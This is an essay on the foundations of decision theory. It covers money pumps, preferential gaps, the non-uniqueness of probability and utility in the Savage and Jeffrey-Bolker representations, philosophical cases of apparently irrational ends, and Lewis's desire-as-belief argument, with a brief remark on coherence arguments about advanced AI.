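A familiar objection is that the axioms exclude some sensible preferences. A parent with one old car and two children might not mind which child gets it, but strictly prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. This violates independence if the only outcomes are that one child or the other gets the car. *Why you must maximize expected utility* answers that getting the car by a coin toss can be a different outcome from getting it by the parent's decision, if the parent cares about the difference.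 The answer is reasonable here, but if we can always redescribe the outcomes, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

### Whether exploitation forces agents to be coherent

A common argument for the axioms is that someone who violates them can lose money for nothing. Suppose a tenant prefers flat A to flat B for its light, B to C for its rent, and C to A for its short walk to work. She lives in C and would pay £100 to move to any flat she likes better. Her landlord charges her £100 to move to B, then £100 to move to A, then £100 to move back to C. She is now £300 poorer and living where she started, and the landlord can repeat the cycle.

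Philosophers call this a *money pump*. She would rather have stayed in C and kept the £300, so we can criticise her without deciding whether light matters more than rent. She could refuse the first move if she foresaw the later ones, so defenders of money pumps look for sequences of offers that would also work on someone who knew every offer in advance.

Some writers on AI safety use a similar argument to predict that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. Their premise is that an agent which does not do so is liable to choose *dominated* strategies, which are worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. They expect advanced systems to avoid such strategies. These writers often credit the premise to "coherence theorems", but Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and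 of Jeffrey and Bolker link axioms to utility functions without reference to dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley mainly criticizes completeness. This is a substantive requirement, though it can look trivial because someone who has to choose between two things will end up with one of them. She can still lack a preference between them, in one of two ways. If she is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to either pot will make her prefer it. But if the choice is between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, she might prefer neither, and adding a dollar to the egg might not change that. Thornley calls this second case a *preferential gap*, and completeness rules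 it out.

Gaps seem to expose her to a different money pump, which Ruth Chang suggested. Suppose she has the egg and $100. She can swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. If she has no preference between the album and the egg, with or without the $100, neither swap goes against her preferences. But if she makes both swaps, she has the egg and has lost $100.

Unlike the tenant, she has no preference for making either swap. Thornley suggests that she adopt a policy of never choosing an option that she strictly prefers less than one she has already turned down. After giving up the egg with $100 for the album, she would then refuse to swap the album for the egg alone.

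Thornley argues that this policy protects her from every money pump for completeness and never makes her act against a preference. The argument assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows what offers are coming, and that she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she gives up X and then has to choose between Y and Z. The policy could make her act against a preference only by ruling out the one she prefers, say Y, and it rules out Y only if she prefers X to Y. But then, by transitivity, she also prefers X to Z, and, foreseeing the choice, she would have kept X.

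In the discussion below the post, a critic replied with a theorem about an agent that can say how much it would pay to switch between any two situations. If nobody can exploit this agent for money through a series of trades, its strict preferences cannot form a cycle. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The critic granted that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. But he thought that Thornley was overstating the importance of an assumption that an informal summary might reasonably leave out, and that others had already questioned whether an agent must have preferences about everything. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics and disagreeing mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious error.

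Following the policy is different from completing her preferences. After giving up the egg with $100, she always chooses the album over the egg alone, as if she preferred it. But if nobody had offered her the egg with $100, she could still choose the egg alone, which someone who really preferred the album would not do.

That reply makes her choice depend on what she has turned down, and *Why you must maximize expected utility* treats such dependence as suspect. The essay concedes that an agent might avoid exploitation by breaking an axiom only where nobody can take advantage. It instead defends the axioms as conditions for steering the world in a consistent direction, and doubts that having had a chance to choose differently at 11:59 could affect which of two plans is better at 12:01. This is a good argument against someone whose view of the plans changes, but it is weaker against the woman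 with the egg, because she never thought either option better and her history only settles a choice that her preferences left open. Completeness therefore still looks like an extra assumption.

Gustafsson's wider argument depends on completeness because, as Thornley points out, his money pumps for the other axioms assume it. The tenant's circular preferences are a fault whether or not rationality requires completeness. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires the axioms, whereas the AI argument needs the different claim that advanced systems will in fact satisfy them.

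An agent with gaps in her preferences does not have a single utility function, but she may have something close to one. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (1995) that incomplete preferences that meet suitable axioms can be represented by a set of expected utilities. For example, every function in the set might value the egg at $5,000, while their values for the album range from $3,000 to $8,000. She prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher. We can then call it a mistake to give up the album for $1,000, but not to choose either the egg or the album over the other. The tenant does not have even a set of utility functions, because no utility function can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

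### Beliefs and desires that yield the same choices

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences, instead of taking the probabilities as given. In his theory, an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. For example, a bet might give a woman an ice cream if her office is hot tomorrow and a sandwich if it is cold. If she would rather bet on a hot office than on a cold one when the prize is the same, Savage inferred that she thinks heat more likely. He built numerical probabilities from many such comparisons, then used these probabilities to measure utilities, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had used dice. His theorem seems to yield exactly one probability function, and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

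But suppose she is indifferent between winning an ice cream if the office is hot and winning one if it is cold. She may think the office is equally likely to be hot or cold and give an ice cream a utility of 10 in either case, so that each bet is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Or she may think a cold office has a probability of 0.8 and a hot one 0.2, and give an ice cream a utility of 6.25 in the cold and 25 in the heat. The bets are then worth 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 and 0.2 × 25 = 5, so she is again indifferent.

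The match extends to all her other bets, provided that heat affects the value of every prize in the same way. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general rule. If probabilities *p* and utilities *u* fit someone's choices, we can replace *p* with any other probabilities *q* that give every state some chance, as long as we also replace the utilities with

u_s(x) = [p(s) / q(s)] × u(x)

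where u_s(x) is the utility of prize *x* in state *s*. In our case, this multiplies the utility of every prize by 0.625 in the cold and by 2.5 in the heat. A sandwich worth 4 on the first account is worth 2.5 in a cold office on the second. The bet that pays an ice cream in the heat and a sandwich in the cold is then worth 7 on both accounts, since 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 and 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 2.5 both come to 7.

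Some of Savage's axioms are meant to stop the value of a prize from varying with the state. They exclude someone who prefers ice cream to soup in the heat and soup to ice cream in the cold, but not someone for whom every prize matters four times as much in the heat, because she ranks the prizes the same way in both. To rule her out, we have to assume that utility does not depend on the state, which none of her choices could confirm.

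A currency example, which Baccelli adapts from earlier work by Schervish and others, shows how arbitrary that assumption can be. Suppose one pound will be worth one dollar if two countries sign a treaty and half a dollar if they don't. A gambler is indifferent between winning a pound if they sign and winning a pound if they don't. If we assume that a pound matters equally to him in both cases, his probability for the treaty is 1/2. But a dollar will buy one pound if they sign and two if they don't, so he would rather bet on no treaty when the prize is a dollar. If we assume instead that a dollar matters equally to him in both cases, his probability for the treaty is 1/3. The same choices therefore give different probabilities, depending on which currency we treat as having constant value to him.

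Representations of this kind raise the question of what the numbers describe. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that even if people have degrees of belief, we cannot test whether Savage's probabilities are those degrees. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that state-dependent utilities and other variants can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, so the two accounts of the woman in the office may still describe different states of mind. On this view, there is a fact about what she believes, even though her choices are not enough to establish it.

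She is coherent on both accounts, but we cannot tell from her choices whether her beliefs are reasonable. If the office has been hot on half of recent days and she knows nothing else about tomorrow, her probabilities are sensible on the first account and badly wrong on the second. An observer cannot tell whether she has misread the evidence or just cares more about everything when the office is hot.

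We could ask her how likely she thinks a hot office is. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives conditions under which an agent's preferences, combined with a separate ranking of how confident she is in different propositions, determine a unique probability function. Many economists have wanted to use only evidence from choices, and asking her goes beyond that.

Another remedy applies if she can influence the state. Suppose she will get an ice cream in any case and can turn up the thermostat, which makes a hot office 10 percentage points more likely. Doing so gains her nothing on the first account, but 0.1 × (25 − 6.25) = 1.875 on the second, so we can tell the two accounts apart by whether she would pay a little to do it. Some decision theorists have held that choices can reveal beliefs only in cases like this, where the agent has some control over what happens. Baccelli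 disputes that, and argues that the problem is less severe for some theories that depart from expected utility.

### Mixing probability with desirability

Richard Jeffrey's theory, which he published in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), does not divide the world into states and consequences. A person has preferences among propositions, including propositions about what she herself does, and she prefers one to another if she would rather learn that it was true. Each proposition has a probability P and a *desirability* V. If A and B cannot both be true, then

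V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theorem that connects this theory to preferences. In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) explains that the central condition is that if A and B are incompatible and someone prefers A to B, then "A or B" falls between them. In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, Bradley (2006) contrasts this with Savage's assumption that every function from events to consequences is an available act, however far-fetched. Jeffrey's agent does not need preferences about such acts.

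The price is that preferences no longer determine probabilities, or even the relative sizes of the gaps between desirabilities. If P and V fit someone's preferences, so do

P′(A) = P(A) × [cV(A) + d]

V′(A) = [aV(A) + b] / [cV(A) + d]

for any numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that meet three conditions. First, *ad* − *bc* must be positive, so that a higher V always means a higher V′. Second, *c*V(A) + *d* must be positive for every proposition that has some chance of being true, so that no probability becomes negative. Third, it must equal 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that probabilities still add up to 1. When *c* is 0, we only change the zero and unit of desirability, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory. When *c* is not 0, we mix desirability into probability.

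Take a proposition X with a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 1, whose negation also has a probability of 0.5 but a desirability of −1. Set *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1:

| Proposition | P | V | P × V | P′ | V′ | P′ × V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.5 |
| X or not-X | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| not-X | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −2 | −0.5 |

Both sets of numbers give the same ranking. But someone with the first set thinks X and not-X equally likely, and finds X as good as not-X is bad. Someone with the second set thinks X three times as likely as not-X, and finds not-X three times as bad as X is good. If we know only their preferences among these propositions, we cannot tell them apart.

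In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Abram Demski explains why this works. He draws each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal distance is its probability and whose vertical distance is its probability times its desirability, so the arrow's slope is the desirability. To join two incompatible propositions with "or", he adds their arrows end to end. Rotating or stretching the whole drawing preserves these sums. It also preserves the order of the slopes, as long as the drawing isn't reflected and every arrow still points to the right.

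In another of Demski's examples, a traveller at a fork does not know which of two worlds she is in and thinks them equally likely. In Left World the left path has a desirability of 1 and the right path −1. In Right World the right path has a desirability of 0.5 and the left path −0.5. If each of the four combinations of world and path has a probability of 0.25, going left has a desirability of 0.25 and going right −0.25, so she goes left. She learns nothing from her choice about which world she is in.

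With the same numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* as before, going left is still better, at about 0.22 against −0.29 for going right. But the probability of Left World is now 2/3 if she goes left and 2/7 if she goes right, as though her choice were evidence about the world. (In Demski's own version, which rotates the drawing the other way, going left is evidence for Right World.) So her preferences also don't determine whether she believes her act and the state of the world are connected.

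This freedom is limited because probabilities can't be negative. With *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, for example, the transformation works only if no possibility has a desirability below −2. If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower bound, *c* has to be 0 and the probabilities are unique. So whether we can separate an agent's beliefs from her desires depends on whether there is any limit to how good or bad things can be for her.

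Some readers of Demski's post doubted that the transformation reveals anything deep about belief. One preferred to derive the laws of probability from conditions on beliefs alone, before introducing preferences. If we have independent evidence of someone's beliefs, such as her own reports, we can reject the transformed probabilities even though they fit her preferences. Another compared the transformation to a standard method in finance, in which analysts explain the same prices either by investors who dislike risk or by investors who don't mind risk but assign different probabilities than the first group to good and bad outcomes.

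Bradley restores uniqueness within the theory of preference by including conditional prospects, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside is off". Given suitable axioms, preferences over these prospects determine one probability function, and one desirability function up to a choice of scale. Part of this result depends on how the theory relates the value of "Y if X" to the value of Y given X. Bradley describes that relation as more a choice of how to represent attitudes than a demand of rationality.

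## Whether some ends are irrational in themselves, 1957 to 2011

The axioms of utility theory allow an agent to want anything, as long as its preferences are consistent. Some philosophers found this too permissive. They invented people whose preferences are consistent enough but still seem wrong, and they explained the fault in different ways.

### The saucer of mud

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what for, he says that it isn't for anything and he just wants it. We would probably look for something about the mud that appeals to him, such as what it symbolizes, how it feels, or the pleasure of having something of his own. Anscombe thought that if he rejects every suggestion and insists that he merely happens to want mud, he is talking nonsense.

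Anscombe's objection concerns what it is to want something. *On Desiring the Desirable* (E. J. Bond, 1981) quotes her requirement that a person "should see what he wants under the aspect of some good". He may be wrong that the thing will bring him that good. If he wants the mud because he thinks it will cure his gout, we can understand him even if it won't. But Anscombe added that the good he has in mind must really be one of the many forms of good. Health is one of them, but being eleven inches from a teaspoon is not, so a man who wants the mud only for that reason has not yet made himself intelligible.

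We cannot redescribe this fault as a false belief, because the man need not believe anything about the mud's merits. He need not be inconsistent either, since he may go straight to the riverbank with a saucer and a spoon. Anscombe denied that we can make sense of his having this end at all, rather than calling the end irrational. If she was right, there are some things that nobody can want for their own sake, whatever their intelligence, which bears on the possibility question as much as on the normative one.

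But the restriction rules out very little. Anscombe thought that even Satan's "Evil be thou my good", from *Paradise Lost*, can be intelligible, because Satan may see his refusal to submit as a kind of freedom. Rawls's grass counter passes her test because he enjoys counting, and the man who wants mud passes if he says he likes the feel of it.

It is also doubtful that a want has to pass the test. Suppose the man crosses the city for his mud, pays for it, and is upset when someone tips it down the sink, but still denies that there is anything good about it. He would baffle us, but we could predict what he would do next, and it would be odd to say that he wanted nothing. Anscombe herself called trying to get a thing the primitive sign of wanting it. Wallace's objection to Korsgaard, that a person can pursue an end while seeing nothing good in it, applies here too. It is easier to accept a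 weaker version of Anscombe's point, that we should hesitate to ascribe such a want while another explanation is available. David Lewis later built something like this into his account of how we interpret one another.

### Future-Tuesday-Indifference

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes, he cares about what is happening to him in the normal way. On Monday he would therefore choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a mildly painful one on Wednesday.

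Parfit ruled out every false belief that might explain this. The man knows how much the operation will hurt. He knows that he himself will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. He doesn't think that suffering on Tuesdays builds character or pleases a god. He prefers the agony simply because it will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit said that this is no reason. Parfit objected that the man draws an arbitrary line, just as an altruist would if he cared about the suffering of everyone within a mile of him and hardly at all about anyone further away.

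On Monday the man can still have an ordinary utility function. Suppose the agony has a value of −100 and the mild pain −1, and he multiplies the value of anything that happens on a future Tuesday by 0 but leaves the values for other days unchanged. The Tuesday operation is then worth 0 to him and the Wednesday operation −1.

His preferences are inconsistent over time, though. Suppose the hospital has booked his operation for Wednesday. On Monday he pays £10 to move it to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he starts to care about the pain he is about to feel, and he pays another £10 to move it back, which leaves him £20 poorer with his original booking. Unlike the tenant with circular preferences among flats, he has coherent preferences on each day, but they change overnight. The same thing can happen to anyone who pays on Friday for an early exercise class and pays on Saturday to get out of it.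 The patient could avoid the loss by choosing a hospital that doesn't allow changes. He would then suffer the agony without wasting money, and Parfit would still call his choice on Monday irrational. So the inconsistency does not explain the fault Parfit had in mind.

One might instead explain it by comparing ends with theories. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the simpler one, and we would want a special reason before believing that all metals expand when heated except on Tuesdays. Perhaps ends with arbitrary exceptions are unreasonable in the same way. A Humean will answer that we distrust arbitrary exceptions in theories because they are likely to make the theory false. An exception in what someone wants can't make the want false unless there is something wants are supposed to get right, and the two sides disagree about whether there is.

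Broome later proposed requirements of rationality that would forbid preferences based on differences like this one. Nick Bostrom used the Tuesday case to argue that an agent could be highly intelligent without being rational in such a demanding sense.

### The radio man

In "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993), Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw to be off. The disposition is basic, so he would not be acting in order to hear anything, such as music or the news, or to avoid silence. Quinn could not see how such a state would give him even a weak reason to turn on a radio, including one within easy reach when he would lose nothing by doing so.

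Anscombe would ask whether this man really wants the radios on. Quinn granted that the man is in a state that works the way many Humeans think wanting works, since he notices when a radio is off and tries to turn it on. But Quinn denied that such a state gives anyone a reason to act. He concluded that when our desires do seem to give us reasons, it is because we see something worthwhile in what we want.

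The radio man, too, has no false beliefs. He is right that the radio is off and that the knob will turn it on. If he always reaches for the knob, he is instrumentally rational, and if he prefers more switched-on radios to fewer, he can have a coherent utility function. In real life his urge would soon conflict with his other ends, for example by making him late for work when he passed an electrical shop, and we could criticise him for that. Quinn's example excludes this criticism by stipulating that turning on radios doesn't interfere with his other ends.

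Quinn's conclusion affects how we assess the pursuit of ends, as well as the ends themselves. The radio man is more skilful than a man who tries to turn on radios but keeps pulling out the plug. But if neither has any reason to turn on radios, the skilful man has no more reason to do what he does than the clumsy man has, and it is hard to see why his efficiency should make him more rational. We can accept this and still measure his efficiency, just as a locksmith can judge how well a burglar picks a lock.

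Humeans usually reply that Quinn left out too much of what desire involves. A person who really desires something also tends to think about it, enjoy the prospect of it, and feel disappointed if it doesn't happen. If the radio man has all of these responses, so that a silent radio troubles him and a working one delights him, it no longer seems absurd that he has some reason to turn the knob. But Quinn could agree and say that delight is worth having, so the revised example supplies the value that was missing. The original example is therefore good evidence that a bare disposition to act gives no reason, but much weaker evidence that a desire with all these features gives none when its object is worthless.

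### Street's defence of the Tuesday man

Sharon Street replied to Parfit in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She holds that what a person has reason to do depends ultimately on what that person values. Critics of this view often describe an ideally coherent eccentric, someone whose values fit together perfectly but are bizarre or horrible, and point out that on Street's view he has reason to act on them. Street argued that such examples persuade us because they are so brief. We imagine someone much like ourselves with one strange gap in his concerns, and we assume the gap must clash with the rest of his life. If we imagine in detail someone whose concerns don't clash, he looks more like a different sort of creature than a person making a mistake.

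*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, sets out her two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight and he regrets having booked the operation. Street pointed out that he would then be at war with himself, plotting on Monday to make sure he suffers on Tuesday, and trying on Tuesday to escape. He might have to give a friend his car keys on Monday night so that he can't leave the hospital in the morning. We would certainly think something had gone wrong in such a life, but we can explain this by the conflict between his plans at different times, without calling any single end irrational.

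Alternatively, he might not mind pain on Tuesdays even while he is having it. He reads the newspaper while the dentist drills, and on Wednesday he has no regrets. Booking all his dental work for Tuesdays is then a sensible way to save on anaesthetic. His life never goes badly by his own standards, and it is hard to say what mistake he is making.

Defenders of Parfit can answer that this changes his example, in which the man cares about his pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. A man who doesn't mind what he feels on Tuesdays is arguably not in agony then, so Parfit would not object to his choice.

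The blog post argues for a third way to read the case. One candidate draws on a distinction from Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). Parfit thought that disliking the sensation of pain is neither rational nor irrational, like disliking the sound of squeaking chalk, but that we can have reasons for a desire *about* such sensations, such as the desire not to be in pain tomorrow. Suppose the man hates the sensation on Tuesday as much as anyone would and screams throughout, but never prefers, before, during or afterwards, to have chosen the mild pain on Wednesday. His plans never conflict, and his agony is real. Parfit could say that this man has a strong reason to avoid the agony, because of what it will be like, and that he fails to respond to that reason.

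Some Humeans would agree that he has such a reason, because he will dislike the sensation intensely when he has it. But he doesn't care now about what he will dislike on Tuesday. If his future dislikes give him reasons anyway, then he must give weight to Tuesday, and this already restricts his ends. Parfit made a more general argument in 2011. He imagined someone who knows all the relevant facts, deliberates carefully, and still has no desire to avoid agony at some later time. Theories that base all reasons on present desires imply that this person has no reason to avoid it. Parfit thought the person obviously does have a reason, and concluded that those theories are false.

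Street would accept the implication and deny that it is absurd. Almost every actual person cares about future agony, so her view gives almost every actual person a reason to avoid it. Both sides agree that the imagined man is coherent, but they disagree about what our reaction to him shows. Parfit took it to show that the man overlooks a reason, whereas Street could say that it shows how much *we* care about agony. Describing his life more fully would make him easier to understand, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement. Someone who believes the earth is flat can have consistent maps and a detailed explanation of sunsets and still be mistaken. The Tuesday man is mistaken in the same way only if there is a truth about what he should care about.

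### Lewis's test of whether desires could follow beliefs about value

If desires can be right or wrong, a natural suggestion is that a rational person desires things to the extent that she believes them to be good. An unreasonable belief about value could then give someone an unreasonable desire, so we could no longer assess her ends separately from her beliefs.

Lewis (1988), in *Desire as Belief*, imagined that your department is choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, and is affable, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite but a slightly better philosopher. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. An opponent of Hume says that your belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis answered that some desires are "warm" and others "cold". You look forward to having Neiss as a colleague, but you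 also want to hire the best candidate, though without the same enthusiasm, and this cold desire moves you to vote for Meane.

This leaves open whether a belief about what is good could fix how strong a rational person's desires are. Lewis stated the idea as an equation within Jeffrey's decision theory. He wrote A° ("A-halo") for the proposition that it is good that A is true. If we ignore degrees of goodness and measure desirability V from 0 to 1, the *desire-as-belief thesis* is that every rational agent satisfies

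V(A) = P(A°)

for every proposition A. Lewis argued that nobody can keep to this while also revising her beliefs in the ordinary way.

A small example shows how the problem arises. Let A be the proposition that the department appoints Meane, and suppose that the appointment has a value of 1 if Meane is the better philosopher and 0 otherwise. A° is then true exactly when Meane is the better philosopher. You are waiting for the decision, and your probability for A° is *x*. You think that your colleagues have an 80% chance of choosing Meane if Meane is better and a 20% chance if not. In Jeffrey's theory, V(A) measures how much you would welcome the news that A is true, and this news would be evidence that Meane is better. So

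V(A) = 0.8*x* / [0.8*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*)]

V(A) and P(A°) are equal if *x* is 0 or 1, but if *x* is 0.5, V(A) is 0.8 and P(A°) is 0.5. Lewis's 1988 proof generalizes this. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that when evidence shifts your probabilities, the probability of A° changes as a linear function of the shift, while the desirability of A changes as one linear function divided by another. Even if the two are equal at first, some shift will make them unequal, except in trivial cases.

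Lewis gave a simpler proof in 1996 using *conditionalisation*, the standard rule for learning. Under this rule, your probability for any proposition after you learn E is your old probability for it given E. V_A(A) denotes how desirable A is to you once you have learned that A is true.

1. By the thesis, V(A) = P(A°).
2. The thesis still holds after you learn A, so V_A(A) = P(A° | A).
3. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is, so V_A(A) = V(A). This premise is known as *Invariance*.
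4. Therefore P(A° | A) = P(A°), so your probability that A is good does not depend on whether A is true.

But you can satisfy the last line now and violate it after learning something new. Suppose you give each of the four combinations of A and A° a probability of 1/4. A colleague who has seen the papers then tells you that at least one of A and A° is true.

| Possibility | Before | After learning "A or A°" |
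|---|---|---|
| A is true and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is true and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A is false and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the conversation, P(A°) and P(A° | A) were both 1/2. Afterwards P(A°) is 2/3, but P(A° | A) is still 1/2. The thesis implies that you now desire A to degree 2/3 but would desire it to degree 1/2 if you learned that A was true, which contradicts Invariance. To avoid the contradiction, you would have to ignore your colleague or revise your beliefs by some other rule. Lewis thought it more reasonable to give up the thesis.

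Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reports that Graham Oddie called the argument "a massive problem for realism about value" and that Ruth Weintraub thought it entailed subjectivism about ethics. But the proof doesn't require A° to be about objective value. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, point out that A° could equally mean that A would satisfy the agent's own considered desires. If the argument works, it also refutes a modest claim that many Humeans would like to keep, that a rational person desires things to the extent that she expects them to satisfy her. This is a reason to suspect that the fault lies in the equation or in Invariance rather than in the general idea of connecting desires to beliefs about value.

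### Replies to Lewis

Huw Price replied in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989). He proposed that how much you desire A should match your probability that A is good *given that A is true*:

V(A) = P(A° | A)

In the hiring example, P(A° | A) and V(A) are both 0.8 when *x* is 0.5. In the table, P(A° | A) stays at 1/2 when your colleague speaks. Learning A doesn't change it either, because it is already conditional on A, so Invariance holds automatically.

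As Campbell reconstructs his reply, Lewis argued that Price's equation amounts to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. All rational agents would then have the same ultimate desire, for G. Lewis did not claim that the equation was inconsistent. He called the result "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". He had meant to refute people who think that beliefs fix desires but allow that two rational people with the same evidence might value different things. Campbell answers that G need not be the same for everyone, because even if each agent measures outcomes by some standard, it does not follow that they all use the same one.

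This answer protects Price's equation but weakens it as an objection to the Humean view. If each person has her own G, the grass counter's G may be that he counts a great deal of grass. His desires then match his probabilities for G perfectly, which gives us no ground for criticising him. A critic of his end needs the version with one standard for everyone, which Lewis, strikingly, did not refute.

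Campbell also tries to save the original equation. He argues that if the thesis is true, A° must behave like a conditional, so that your probability for A° always equals your probability that something good happens given A. Lewis's table would then be illegitimate, because it treats A and A° as separate propositions that we can combine freely. But Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way. Campbell notes that philosophers dispute that result. If it is correct, he has only replaced one refutation of the thesis with another.

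Hájek and Pettit start from the order of the quantifiers in Lewis's thesis, which assigns each A a single proposition A° for all agents and states of mind. They suggest that A° might instead vary with the agent's probabilities and desires, as "I am hungry" expresses different propositions when different people say it. When your colleague speaks, what you mean by "good" may change with your probabilities, so the equation can survive. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy, because for almost any degree of desire we can find *some* proposition with the same probability.

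Hájek and Pettit reply that the variation need not be arbitrary, since well-known ethical theories already imply it. On a subjectivist theory, "A is good" means that the speaker approves of A. This answers Lewis's objection but makes it harder to show that an end is irrational. When the Tuesday man says that agony next Tuesday would not be bad, he is correctly reporting his own attitude. The theory also makes it hard to explain how he and Parfit disagree. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that one of them has made a mistake, but the Tuesday man has no reason to think that his mind works like Parfit's.

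Their other example is more useful to a critic of ends. On some consequentialist theories, the right act for you is the one that produces the most good on average, given your own probabilities. Your beliefs then affect which act is right without necessarily affecting what is good, so you could still be wrong about what is good.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, distinguish non-evaluative facts about a possible world, such as who gets the job, from evaluative facts, such as what makes an appointment good. Suppose you treat the two as independent, so that the probability of a world is the probability of its non-evaluative facts multiplied by that of its evaluative facts. Then, as long as A is purely non-evaluative and A° purely evaluative, learning non-evaluative facts never changes your probability for A°, and you can satisfy both the thesis and Invariance before and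 after learning them. Lewis's "A or A°" causes trouble because it is partly about who gets the job and partly about value.

In the hiring example, A° is not purely evaluative, because whether the appointment is good depends on who is the better philosopher. Bradley and List accept this kind of limit. They think the most defensible version of the thesis applies only to propositions that settle *every* non-evaluative fact, and that for other propositions desire may not match belief.

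Where A and A° are correlated, they would give up Invariance. Their example concerns how we judge athletes by performance in a decathlon. Someone who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump may prefer worlds in which the high jump counts for more in being a good athlete. If she learned that she was going to do well in the 100 metres, she might prefer the opposite. What she expects to happen affects how much she welcomes one standard over another, so learning a fact can reasonably change how she evaluates a world. They conclude that three claims cannot all be true, and that each party can drop one:

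| Position | Desire for A matches belief that A is good | Learning A never changes the desire for A | A and A° are sometimes correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humean | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Anti-Humean who keeps fact and value independent | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Anti-Humean who allows correlations | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

Stefánsson and Bradley add that Invariance conflicts with the usual version of Jeffrey's own theory. That theory holds the desirability of "B or not-B" constant, usually at 0, because a proposition that is certain to be true is never news. The desirability of "B or not-B" is also the average of V(B) and V(not-B), weighted by their probabilities. As you become more confident of B, the weight on not-B shrinks, so V(B) has to approach 0. Jeffrey concluded that nobody can desire what she already believes to be true. If V measures how welcome the news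 of a proposition would be, this is reasonable, and Lewis was wrong to assume that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged.

Dropping Invariance does not rescue Lewis's equation. Stefánsson and Bradley give a separate counterexample to every version that allows only two levels of goodness, meant to cover versions based on causal decision theory, which weighs outcomes by what an act would bring about rather than what it would be evidence for. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, had suggested causal decision theory as one way for an anti-Humean to escape Lewis's argument. It helps in the hiring example because appointing Meane would not *make* Meane a better philosopher, so the causal value of the appointment is 0.5, equal to P(A°).

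Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, defended a better candidate for the link between desire and value: a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its *expected goodness*, which averages over how good it might be. In the hiring example, the expected goodness of the appointment given that it happens is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which is V(A). Broome argued that this view is consistent with decision theory and that both Humeans and their opponents should accept it. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, later proved that the thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Stefánsson and Bradley avoid inconsistency by letting the content of propositions about value vary, as Hájek and Pettit did.

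If rational desire does match expected goodness, Parfit's hedonist could be going wrong in two ways. He may believe that agony is as bad on a Tuesday as on any other day and still not care about agony on future Tuesdays. His desires then fail to match his own beliefs about value, and we can call him incoherent without taking a view on how bad agony is. Or he may believe that agony on a future Tuesday isn't bad. In that case his desires match his beliefs, and a critic has to show that the belief is false, which decision theory cannot do.

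## Whether coherence means anything without standards for ends, 1991 onwards

A Humean can avoid judging whether agony on a Tuesday is bad, and criticise people only for preferences that conflict with one another. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome argued that this position is unstable. To say that someone's preferences conflict, we need to know which outcomes count as the same, and he thought we can't settle that without deciding which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about.

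In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguished two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean holds that no preference can be irrational, and adds no constraints on patterns of preferences. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks some patterns are irrational. She accepts a constraint on means: if you prefer the result of act A to the result of act B, and don't prefer either act for its own sake, it is irrational to prefer B to A. She also accepts consistency constraints, such as transitivity and the other axioms of decision theory.

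### Maurice's holidays

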